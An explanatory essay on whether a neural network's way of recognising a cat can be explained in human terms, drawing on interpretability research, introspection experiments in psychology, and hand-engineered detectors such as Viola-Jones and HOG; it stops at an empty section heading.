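# Can a neural network's way of recognising a cat be told in human terms?

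## How an image classifier arrives at the answer "cat", and what explaining it would mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on example pictures. Anyone with a copy of such a network can read all the constants and repeat the calculation, but nobody can turn them into a short, true account of how the network tells a cat from a dog. Interpretability researchers try to find out what networks have learned and why they behave as they do.

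### From pixels to activations

A picture enters the classifier as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. At 800 by 600 pixels, the size that Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) use in their Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, that makes 1.44 million numbers. You can learn little about whether there is a cat from any single number, and all of them change if the camera moves slightly, even though the cat is the same. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel also works badly. Li and colleagues show three altered copies of a photograph, one with parts covered, one shifted by one pixel and one tinted, which are all equally far from the original by this measure. They observe that there is no obvious way to write a program that recognises a cat, as there is for sorting a list of numbers.

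Networks get around this with layers. A layer is a set of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the total, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Without this rule, each class score would be just a weighted sum of the pixels, however many layers the network had. Units in the first layer receive pixel values, units in the second receive the first layer's activations, and so on. Lecture slides by Batra show that AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, has five layers whose units each cover a small patch of the image or the previous layer, then two layers of 4,096 units, and a last layer with 1,000 class scores.

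The activations of one layer form a vector (a list of numbers), which is the network's representation of the picture at that depth. If a unit responds to a property of the picture, such as striped fur, researchers call that property a feature. The network's design doesn't require a unit to respond to a property that has a name, or to only one property, and many units respond to several unrelated things.

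### The last step

The network's last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it. A toy network might have just three activations in that earlier layer, two of which match something a person would name.

| Activation | Value | Cat weight | Adds to cat score | Dog weight | Adds to dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fur texture" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
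| "pointed ear" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| no name | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | | | 3.7 | | 3.1 |

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Here e^3.7 is about 40.4 and e^3.1 about 22.2, so "cat" gets 40.4 / 62.6, or about 65%, and "dog" gets about 35%.

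Suppose someone explains this decision from the two named activations alone, saying that the animal is a cat because it has fur and pointed ears. The scores become 2.5 against 1.3, and softmax gives "cat" about 77%. The answer is still right, but the explanation overstates the network's confidence because it omits a term that favoured "dog". It also treats fur as evidence for "cat", although fur texture adds 1.0 to both scores and cancels out. Setting fur texture to zero leaves "cat" at 65%, whereas setting "pointed ear" to zero makes the scores 2.2 and 2.8, which changes the answer to "dog".

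AlexNet's last step has the same form, with 4,096 terms in each sum instead of three.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets the network's weights, starting from arbitrary values and using a large set of pictures labelled with the correct answers. A loss function measures how bad the network's output is on each picture. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In an example from Li and colleagues, the correct class "cat" scores 3.2 while two wrong classes score 5.1 and −1.7. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 13%, for a loss of 2.04. An untrained network with ten classes gives each about 10%, for a loss of about 2.3, and a perfect answer would have a loss of zero.

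Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight in every layer would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Training consists of repeating this over many batches of pictures.

For the last layer, the update can be worked out by hand. When the picture is a cat, each cat weight grows by the step size, times the gap between the predicted probability of "cat" and 1, times the activation. In the toy network, with a step size of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 0.35 × the activation, and with only two classes the dog weights shrink by the same amounts. The cat weights become 0.57, 1.05 and 0.51, the dog weights become 0.43, 0.15 and 0.49, and the probability of "cat" rises from 65% to about 84%. The weights on the unnamed activation changed most because its value was the largest. That activation counted towards "dog" before the step and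 now counts slightly towards "cat". Real training averages over many pictures and changes the earlier layers as well, so single steps have smaller effects. The procedure never uses the activations' names, which people add afterwards if they can.

### Systems that nobody trained to classify cats

Many current systems recognise cats although nobody trained them as cat classifiers. They descend from image-text models such as CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One of CLIP's two networks turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector in the same space. They were trained on 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. Training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To get a classifier, a user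 writes "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog" and picks the text whose vector is closer to the picture's. Radford and colleagues point out that this is the same last step as in an ordinary classifier, with the text vectors serving as the class weights, followed by softmax. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

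That result is now dated. *SigLIP 2* (2025), which presents a successor, reports 78.2% for one of its smaller versions, against 68.3% for a comparable CLIP model. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 625 ImageNet classes with corrected labels. The largest SigLIP 2 model tested scored 87.1%, the best conventional classifier 90.0%, and GPT-4o, a general chat model from 2024, 82.4%. Image-text models also supply the visual part of many chat models, and SigLIP 2 versions took the first six places in the ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Captions attach words to the class weights but not to the individual activations those weights multiply, so the difficulty with the third row of the table applies here too.

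### What people mean by an explanation

One answer to why a network output "cat" is the full calculation, with every pixel value, weight and sum. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that this counts as an explanation by a standard philosophers of science have long used. The weights and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class act as laws, the pixel values are the facts, and the output follows by deduction. A bigger network makes the deduction longer but no less valid. The argument is hard to fault, but the full calculation doesn't help a reader understand how the network recognises cats. AlexNet's last layer alone holds about 4.1 million weights, and reading them at one per second would take 47 days.

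Someone else could answer by describing how the network was trained. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a neural network used in a hospital to grade the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in testing it matched expert assessments 77% of the time across four grades. The training procedure and the data can explain why such a network is usually right, but not why it graded one particular mammogram as dense. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Lipton gives an example in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. If the only orange objects in the training pictures are basketballs, a classifier might learn to call everything orange a basketball. It would score well on test pictures from the same collection, and an accurate history of its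 training would describe pictures of basketballs without revealing that the classifier relied on colour.

Most people want neither of these. Vincenzo Innocente, a physicist at CERN, said in Scientific American's 2016 article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, "I am not satisfied with just distinguishing cats from dogs." He added that a scientist wants to be able to say what the difference is. That calls for a simple story, a short account in ordinary words of how the trained network decides, which a person could follow to reach the same decision. Erasmus and colleagues would call this interpretation, by which they mean turning an explanation into a more understandable one. In their view, networks were always explainable, but people seldom understand the explanations.

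"Interpretable" has no single meaning either, and Lipton separates several. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its entire calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for instance whether someone can prove that training ends in a unique solution. People or programs produce post hoc explanations after the fact, as a sentence of justification, a heat map over the picture or a set of similar examples, and these often don't show how the model works. The toy network is simulatable with a pencil, but it isn't decomposable, because its third activation makes no intuitive sense on its own. Lipton also rejects the common belief that plain weighted sums are interpretable and deep networks are not, since no reader can follow a sum with enough terms either.

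### Three tests for a simple story

The explanation has to be short. There is no agreed limit, and Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, though human capacities keep the range fairly narrow. A sentence would be short enough and a page probably would be, but a book is doubtful. There is also an argument that trained networks may have no compact description, in which case no explanation that short would exist.

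It also has to use words that people know or can learn. Erasmus and colleagues imagine an explanation that depends on an unexplained variable *v*, which becomes intelligible once somebody finds out that *v* stands for "radiologically white tissue". A layperson may not know the phrase but can learn it. Someone might similarly find a name for the nameless activation in the toy network by studying enough pictures that increase it, but this isn't guaranteed. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, and they deliberately leave room for concepts that have no natural human description.

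The story also has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. It isn't enough for the story to give the same answer as the network, as the 77% story showed. A better check is to change the feature the story names and see how the output responds. In the toy network, "because of the pointed ears" passes this check and "because of the fur" fails it. Faithfulness is the test people are most likely to skip, because a fluent story shows no outward sign of failing it. Lipton warns that tuning explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are plausible but misleading.

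Erasmus and colleagues describe a similar scheme by Watson and Floridi, who score explanations for accuracy, simplicity and relevance. In that scheme, simplicity means how well a given person understands the explanation, so it covers both length and wording. For explaining how a network recognises a cat, it's better to treat length and wording separately. "Add 0.4 times the third activation to the cat score" is brief and exact, but useless to anyone who doesn't know what the third activation responds to.

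Some networks do have stories that pass all three tests. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a military vehicle, but the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge. According to Scientific American, he found the reason only after extensively testing how the network responded to different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road. That story explains the swerve in one sentence of everyday words.

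### One decision or the whole classifier

An explanation can cover a single picture or everything the classifier does. Erasmus and colleagues call one explanation local relative to another if it explains only a subset of the same outputs. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. The simpler explanation that the output equals the input is local because it is true for positive inputs but wrong for every negative one.

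The same problem arises with cat pictures. For the toy picture, "the pointed ears decided it" is a fair account. It fails as a rule for the whole network, because with the same fur and ears the answer changes to "dog" as soon as the nameless activation rises above 6.0. Someone who knew only the explanation for this picture would not be able to foresee that change. Innocente was asking for a general account that holds for any cat and any dog.

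Much of the work on explaining classifiers focuses on single decisions, probably because they are much easier to explain. One popular kind of explanation is the saliency map, which marks the regions of a picture where a change would most affect the score. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Thousands of these maps would therefore not explain the classifier as a whole unless somebody also found out what they have in common.

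## What people can and cannot say about how they recognise a cat

When asked how they know that a picture shows a cat, people tend to mention whiskers, pointed ears and a tail. These features describe a cat fairly well, but checking for them is not a reliable way to sort pictures. Foxes and many dogs have all three, and people can recognise a sleeping cat from behind when all they see is a rounded heap of fur. Adding an exception such as "unless the snout is long" helps a little, but a cat sniffing the camera lens would then be classed as a fox because its snout looks long up close.

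The words in the rule need explaining too. A program that starts from 1.44 million pixel values would need a way to decide which pixels belong to an ear and what makes the ear pointed, for every angle, coat colour and kind of light. The rule leaves almost all of this to the listener's vision, and a person who follows it doesn't notice because their eyes and brain have already found the ears.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory on this gap. He starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example is that we can pick out a face we know from a million others, yet usually can't say how. Polanyi considers the objection that people can tell more when they have better means of expression, as when police get a likeness from a witness by offering a collection of noses, mouths and other features to choose from.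 He replies that the witness still can't say how they match the pieces to the remembered face. Similarly, someone who says a cat has pointed ears can't say how they match that description to the ears they see.

Polanyi's claim is about what people can tell. It doesn't settle whether somebody else could find out how they recognise a cat, or whether what they do say about it is true.

### Reasons that people give with confidence

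People usually cannot answer questions about how they perceive things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the University of Michigan psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) thought it would be absurd to ask someone how far they had relied on converging parallel lines when judging depth. But people answer fluently when asked why they bought something or why they like someone. To find out where these answers come from, Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small experiments in which they varied a possible cause and then asked people about it.

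In one of them, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which the researchers expected to make them think of Tide when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising them doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. Even that doesn't show much insight, because for some words far more students claimed an influence than could have been influenced, and for others nobody claimed one.

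In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also named causes that had no effect. Of the students who watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect on any of the ratings.

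Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people judge what would plausibly have caused their responses, as an outsider would, rather than observing the actual causes. People are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The best support comes from an experiment with a tragic scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Leaving out a description of a messy crib changed the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Other students, who had read the scene without it, predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group reported, so reading the description gave people no better idea of how it had affected them.

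*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own data could reflect demand characteristics, which are hints in an experiment about the answer the researcher wants. In the film study, for example, the experimenter apologised for the noise and then asked whether it had affected the ratings, and a polite student might well say yes. The paper also argues that the comparison with outsiders is confounded, because people who did have access to a plausible cause would report the same thing as an outsider who guessed it, so agreement alone can't show that access is missing. Other critics reanalysed an experiment that Nisbett had run with Nancy Bellows and found clear evidence that participants did have some access.

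Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded part of this. The people who chose stockings may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and the experiments don't rule out accurate reports under other conditions, for instance if someone trained people and interrupted them in the middle of a decision. The claim that people have no access at all to their own mental processes therefore goes beyond the evidence. The narrower claim that a confident reason isn't evidence of a cause until somebody varies the cause and sees whether the response changes seems safe to me.

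In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect individual people giving reasons that couldn't be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons for the choice. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

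Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. They noticed at most 27% even when the two faces were dissimilar and they could look for as long as they liked. Across all conditions, the total was at most 26%, including participants who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

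Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between those and the rest. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so an explanation given after a swap could still include some of the true reason. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. Tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

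These experiments tested preferences, and a preference between two strangers' faces may be slight. Nobody has shown that a person handed a picture of a dog will explain why it's a cat. But an invented reason can sound just like a real one, for cats as well as faces, so we can't tell whether the ears mattered from how fluently someone says "because of the ears".

### Describing a face and then recognising it

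In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler tested how describing a face affects recognising it. Participants watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up, and those who had described him were about 25% worse at identifying him.

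Later studies found smaller effects, and a meta-analysis in 2001 put the average at about 12%. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) therefore organised a replication, reported in *Registered replication report*, for which 31 laboratories registered their plans before collecting data. Participants watched the original 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and chose from a line-up of eight faces. The protocol mistakenly put a 20-minute crossword after the description instead of before it. When one laboratory noticed, 22 laboratories ran a second round in the intended order.

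The mistake was useful because the two rounds gave different results. Participants who described the robber straight after the video and then did the crossword were only 4% less likely to pick him than the control group. Participants who did the crossword first and wrote the description just before the line-up were 16% less likely. These results support the effect, but at well under its original size in both rounds. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself*, took them as unequivocal support. The results also count against the idea that putting a face into words simply damages the memory, since the harm nearly vanished when people described the robber straight after the video. The rounds differed both in how old the memory was when people described it and in how soon the line-up followed, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

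Applied to cats, the finding suggests that describing a cat draws on something other than what we use to recognise one, and that describing it can briefly interfere with recognition. The finding doesn't show that the descriptions were false, since a witness may correctly report a large nose and still fail to convey what distinguishes the man from seven others.

### Sexing chicks in one minute

A short instruction works very well for at least one difficult visual skill, telling female chicks from males. Egg producers want to separate them soon after hatching, because feeding the males wastes money. A professional sexer gently presses open the chick's vent and spends about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Experts sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. According to Horsey (2002, *The art of chicken sexing*), they claim that in many cases they have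 no idea how they decide, and just see that a chick is male or female.

The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and Margaret Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. Some sexers had already been describing males as "round" and females as "pointy", and Carlson agreed with the contrast when he saw a sketch of it.

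To test this, Biederman and Shiffrar showed the 18 pictures to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet of instructions. They were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. They should answer "male" if the swelling there was round like a ball or a watermelon, and "female" if it was flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Five professionals judged the same pictures. Because the set contained many rare types, Biederman and Shiffrar also calculated how each group would do if every type were as common as in real flocks.

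| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected with real frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who saw the pictures twice without the sheet did slightly worse the second time, so practice doesn't explain the gain. Instruction also made novices more like professionals in which pictures they got right, with the correlation between the two groups rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

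The novices hadn't overtaken the professionals at sexing live chicks. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the bead and watch how its shape changes. In one picture the camera angle made a female's bead look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong. Sexers needed about 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy at work, but more than three years on average to reach their best, about 99.4%. They spent much of the extra time learning rare types whose bead has no clear shape. The one-minute rule covers the common cases, and for the rest the professionals seem to rely on having seen similar chicks before.

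The rule could be this short because all the useful information is in one small place, and the difference there is of kind rather than degree. A bulge also looks like a bulge from almost any viewpoint. Biederman and Shiffrar call such properties nonaccidental, and note that people tell them apart easily but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature. Their other example is a set of seven tanks, which a reader can sort perfectly after learning that the Warsaw Pact models have a turret with a completely rounded rear. Both rules also have to separate only two classes, because nothing else appears in the pictures.

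No comparable rule is known for telling cats from dogs. Most cats have shorter snouts than most dogs, but that's a difference in length, and pugs are an exception. A picture may also show the animal from any side. Even the chick rule works only for someone who can already see, because it covers where to look and what to look for, but not how the visual system distinguishes a bulge from a hollow.

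The experiment also shows that a skill can have an explanation even when the people who have the skill can't give one. The two researchers worked out the rule from what the expert, Carlson, pointed to and from their own comparison of pictures. The evidence for the rule came from testing it on other people, not from Carlson's word.

### Finding the cues without asking

Researchers can also study how people recognise a cat without asking them to explain it. Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced one such method in *Bubbles* (2001). They cover a picture with a mask with a few soft-edged holes in random places, and record whether the viewer still answers correctly. After many trials, they calculate how often viewers were right when a given spot was visible. If viewers are right 75% of the time overall, 90% of the time when an ear is visible and 75% of the time when a patch of the back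 is visible, then the ear is helping and the back isn't.

Gosselin and Schyns found that the useful regions in photographs of faces depended on what viewers had to decide. The mouth mattered most for judging whether a face had an expression, while the eyes mattered more for identifying the person. There may therefore be no single list of cues for a face, or for a cat, that applies to every decision. People could use different regions to tell a cat from a dog than to tell a cat from a cushion.

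In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* (2016), Shimon Ullman and colleagues tested how little of a picture people need to recognise what it shows. They repeatedly trimmed a little off a corner of a recognisable picture or lowered its resolution, and showed each version to different viewers so that nobody could remember a fuller one. They stopped at minimal images, which most people could still recognise but would fail to recognise after any further reduction. Recognition often dropped suddenly, so two versions that look almost the same to someone who knows the answer could differ greatly in how many people recognised them. If people checked for whiskers and ears separately, one would expect a more gradual decline. The results fit better with a process in which the parts support one another and a small detail can decide how the viewer interprets the rest.

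Infants can't give reasons, but they look longer at things that are new to them. Paul Quinn and Peter Eimas used this in 1996 to study how babies of three to four months tell cats from dogs. They showed the babies a series of photographs of one species, and then a new animal of that species next to one of the other. The babies looked longer at the other species, and so had noticed the difference, when they had seen only the heads but not when they had seen only the bodies. This gives some support to the ordinary story, since ears and whiskers are on the head, but the experiment doesn't show what the babies noticed there. Adults must be able to use other cues as well, since they recognise the curled-up cat from behind.

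Martin Hebart and colleagues went furthest towards a vocabulary. In their 2020 study, people saw pictures of three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. The researchers collected about 1.5 million choices covering 1,854 kinds of object, and fitted a model that gives each object a score of zero or more on a number of dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, and the researchers assumed that people tend to leave out the object outside the most similar pair. If a cat and a dog both score 1.5 on one dimension and a spoon scores 1.5 on another, with zeros elsewhere, the similarity is 2.25 for the cat and dog and zero for the other two pairs. Softmax then turns these similarities into a prediction that people will pick the spoon about 83% of the time.

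The model needed 49 dimensions, which people could name, such as "animal-related", "food-related" or "made of metal". It predicted about 65% of individual choices. Guessing would get 33%, and no model could get more than about 67% because people disagree with each other. So a few dozen nameable properties account for nearly everything predictable about these judgements.

That's a success for the idea of a simple story, but on a different question from how people recognise a cat. The model starts from people's choices and uses no images, so it can't work out from a new photograph how animal-related the thing in it is, which is the whole difficulty in recognising a cat. The 49 dimensions describe how objects are arranged in people's minds once they've recognised them, not how the eye and brain recognise them.

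### Hinton's argument against demanding explanations

In a 2018 WIRED interview, *Google's AI Guru Wants Computers to Think More Like Brains*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people can't explain how they do most of what they do. He gave the example of hiring, where the decision rests partly on gut feelings and asking someone to explain it forces them to "make up a story". He thought neural networks have a similar problem, so he argued that requiring AI systems to be explainable would be a disaster. He said regulators should judge the systems by how they perform, for example by testing whether they're biased or whether a self-driving car kills fewer people than a human driver.

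Others have drawn the same comparison. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, points out in *The limits of explainability* that an expert skier can't explain what she does, and nobody learns to ski from written instructions alone. Hinton later told WNYC Studios that today's big AI systems are "much more similar to people than they are to computer programs".

The evidence partly supports Hinton's premise about people. People do make up stories, and neither they nor their listeners can tell from how a story sounds whether it is made up. But "forcing" is too strong, because some of Johansson's participants gave reasons that could only have come from their original choice, and the sexers who said "round" and "pointy" were right. Hiring is also a poor comparison for recognising a cat, because it involves deliberate reasoning as well as gut feeling, and an employer can check a stated reason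 against the candidates who were turned down.

The step from people to networks is weaker. It would work if the only way to explain a network were to ask it. Asking is indeed a bad way, and chat models' descriptions of their own reasoning need the same checks as people's. But Biederman and Shiffrar didn't rely on the sexers' own accounts, and Gosselin and Schyns didn't ask for any. A researcher may be able to explain a decision that the person who made it can't. Hinton's preference for testing performance is reasonable where good tests exist. However, a performance test covers only the situations that someone thought to include, and the network that steered by roadside grass did well until it came to a bridge.

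Philosophers have argued about whether it's fair to ask more of machines than of people. John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect that people hold algorithms to too high a standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When we ask a judge or a doctor for reasons, we expect an answer about their beliefs and aims, not their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same kind of answer from an algorithm, and prefer it to an account of the system's inner workings.

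Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is justified in some situations, such as automated transport. If a human driver hits a pedestrian and says he took her for a shadow, he is explaining the accident in terms of his beliefs, and we might have to accept that. We would want a manufacturer with thousands of identical self-driving cars on the road to explain what made the network take her for a shadow, because every other copy will make the same mistake.

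Much of this dispute is about what people are owed, and the answer may well differ between a loan application and a photo album. But people and networks also differ in how well researchers can test what caused a decision. Nobody can return a juror's brain to its state before the trial, change one memory and run the trial again. Researchers routinely do the equivalent with a network, changing one activation and rerunning the same picture. They can repeat this a million times without earlier runs affecting later ones. Johansson's team had to exclude from part of their analysis every trial after a participant first detected a swap, because people who have spotted one swap start looking for others.

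However, researchers can have access to a network's internals without understanding them. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the study of networks with the history of psychology. Behaviourists tried to explain people through stimulus and response alone, much as some methods relate a network's output to its input. From the 1960s, psychologists turned to mental representations, and interpretability researchers have begun to do something similar by studying what a network's activations encode and what it computes from them. These researchers have far better access than psychologists ever had, but models with billions of weights have millions of units, and Davies and Khakzar point out that there is no generally accepted way to decide which units are worth examining.

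## Cat detectors built from features that people designed

Until about 2012, most programs that recognised objects in pictures relied on hand-engineered features, which are measurements whose formulas a person wrote down before any training. People therefore already knew what each feature measured. If any program's way of recognising a cat can be explained simply, a program built this way ought to be a good candidate.

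Researchers developed the three best-known designs mainly for faces and pedestrians, and later adapted them to cats. All three are detectors, so they also find where the object is in the picture. They do this by applying a yes-or-no classifier to rectangular windows at many positions and sizes.

### Dark eyes and bright cheeks

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector from brightness comparisons. Each feature takes two, three or four neighbouring rectangles in a 24-by-24-pixel greyscale window and subtracts the total brightness of some from that of the others. One feature compares a band across the eyes with a band across the upper cheeks. If the average brightness is 60 over the eyes and 110 over the cheeks, the difference is 50, so the window passes a threshold of 30. The real detector uses totals instead of averages,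 which for rectangles of equal size just multiplies the difference and the threshold by the same number.

This feature relies on eyes usually being darker than cheeks. A lamp held below the chin can reverse that by lighting the eye sockets and leaving the upper cheeks in shadow. If the average brightness becomes 95 for the eyes and 80 for the cheeks, the difference is −15 and the face fails the test. Viola and Jones correct for some effects of lighting by dividing each feature's value by the standard deviation of the brightness in the window. In a photograph half as bright, the difference of 50 shrinks to 25, but the standard deviation halves too, so the corrected value stays the same. This correction can't help with the lamp, because a negative difference divided by a positive number is still negative.

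Adding up so many rectangles pixel by pixel would be slow, so the program first computes an integral image, a table that gives the total brightness of everything above and to the left of each position. It can then find the total brightness inside any rectangle with only four look-ups. If the table holds 500 at the rectangle's bottom right corner, 200 at the top right, 180 at the bottom left and 90 at the top left, the total inside is 500 − 200 − 180 + 90 = 210. The program adds the 90 back because the 200 and the 180 both include it, so it has been subtracted twice.

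More than 180,000 of these features fit into a window of only 576 pixels. Viola and Jones used a training method called AdaBoost, a form of boosting, to choose among them. In each round, AdaBoost finds the best threshold for every feature and keeps the feature with the lowest error on the training pictures. It then gives less weight to the pictures that this feature got right, until the ones it got wrong make up half of the total weight. The next feature it picks therefore does well where the previous one failed. At the end, all the chosen features vote, and a feature with error rate *e* gets a vote of log((1 − *e*)/*e*). With natural logarithms, an error rate of 10% gives a vote of 2.2, and one of 45% gives only 0.2.

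Viola and Jones describe the first features chosen as "meaningful and easily interpreted". The first compares the eyes with the cheeks, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. These early features had error rates between 10% and 30%. Later features, which had to deal with the difficult pictures, had error rates between 40% and 50%, so some were barely better than chance.

The complete detector has 6,061 features in a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage has a single feature, the next four have 10, 25, 25 and 50, and the other 33 have about 180 each on average. The program drops a window as soon as the window fails a stage, so in tests it used only about 10 features per window on average. It found 88.4% of the 507 faces in a set of 130 pictures, with 31 false detections. A looser threshold raised the detection rate to 93.9% and the number of false detections to 167.

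The cascade makes some answers much easier to explain than others. When a window fails at the first stage, one short sentence in ordinary words can give the whole reason accurately, for example that the place where the eyes would be is no darker than the place where the cheeks would be. But a window reported as a face has passed all 38 stages, so the whole reason includes thousands of comparisons.

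### Counting edges

In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs described images by their edges instead of their brightness. For each pixel, their program computes the difference in brightness between the left and right neighbours, and between those above and below. If the left neighbour is 60, the right one is 110, and the ones above and below are equal, the pixel lies on a vertical edge of strength 50. The program divides the window into small cells, typically 8 by 8 pixels, and adds up the edge strength in each direction within each cell. It then rescales these totals within overlapping blocks of cells, so that strong and weak contrast give similar numbers.

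An edge can shift by a few pixels within its cell without changing the tally. Its direction also stays the same if its dark and bright sides swap, so lighting that reverses a brightness comparison affects this method much less.

For a pedestrian window of 64 by 128 pixels, with nine directions and blocks of four cells, this comes to 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of them, and the program reports a person if the sum is above a threshold. The last step of a neural network is similar, but here people defined the quantities that go into the sum. The method separated people from background almost perfectly on the standard pedestrian pictures of the time, so Dalal and Triggs put together a harder set of more than 1,800 annotated images of people.

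They could also say roughly what their detector relied on. When they displayed the weights as a picture, the important edges were mostly along the outline of the body, especially at the head, shoulders and feet. This description is easy to understand, but nobody could use it to work out the score of a particular photograph.

### Parts that can move

A single fixed pattern of edges doesn't fit a body that changes shape. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2010) lets parts of the pattern move. Its model has a coarse filter for the whole object and several finer ones for parts, and each filter is a grid of weights on edge tallies. Each part has an expected position relative to the whole. The program also tries the part in other positions, and subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with the square of the distance from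 the expected position.

Suppose the coarse filter for a cat's head scores 1.5, and a part that fits an ear scores 0.4 at its expected position but 1.8 two cells to the left. If the penalty for moving a part is 0.2 times the squared distance, the ear's score there is 1.8 minus 0.8, or 1.0. This is higher than 0.4, so the program uses it, and the total becomes 2.5. Four cells away the penalty is 3.2, so even a match of 2.5 would lower the total by 0.7. For objects that look very different from different sides, Felzenszwalb and colleagues train several such models and use the highest score. Their bicycle detector has one model for side views and another for front views.

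People only marked a box around each object in the training pictures, and training decided where the parts were and what they looked like. Felzenszwalb and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because people might label parts that are of little use to the program. But nothing guarantees that a part corresponds to an ear. Before anyone can say "the head fits and the left ear is slightly out of place", someone has to look at the part and decide whether "ear" is a fair name, much as with the units of a neural network.

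### Why cats were harder than faces

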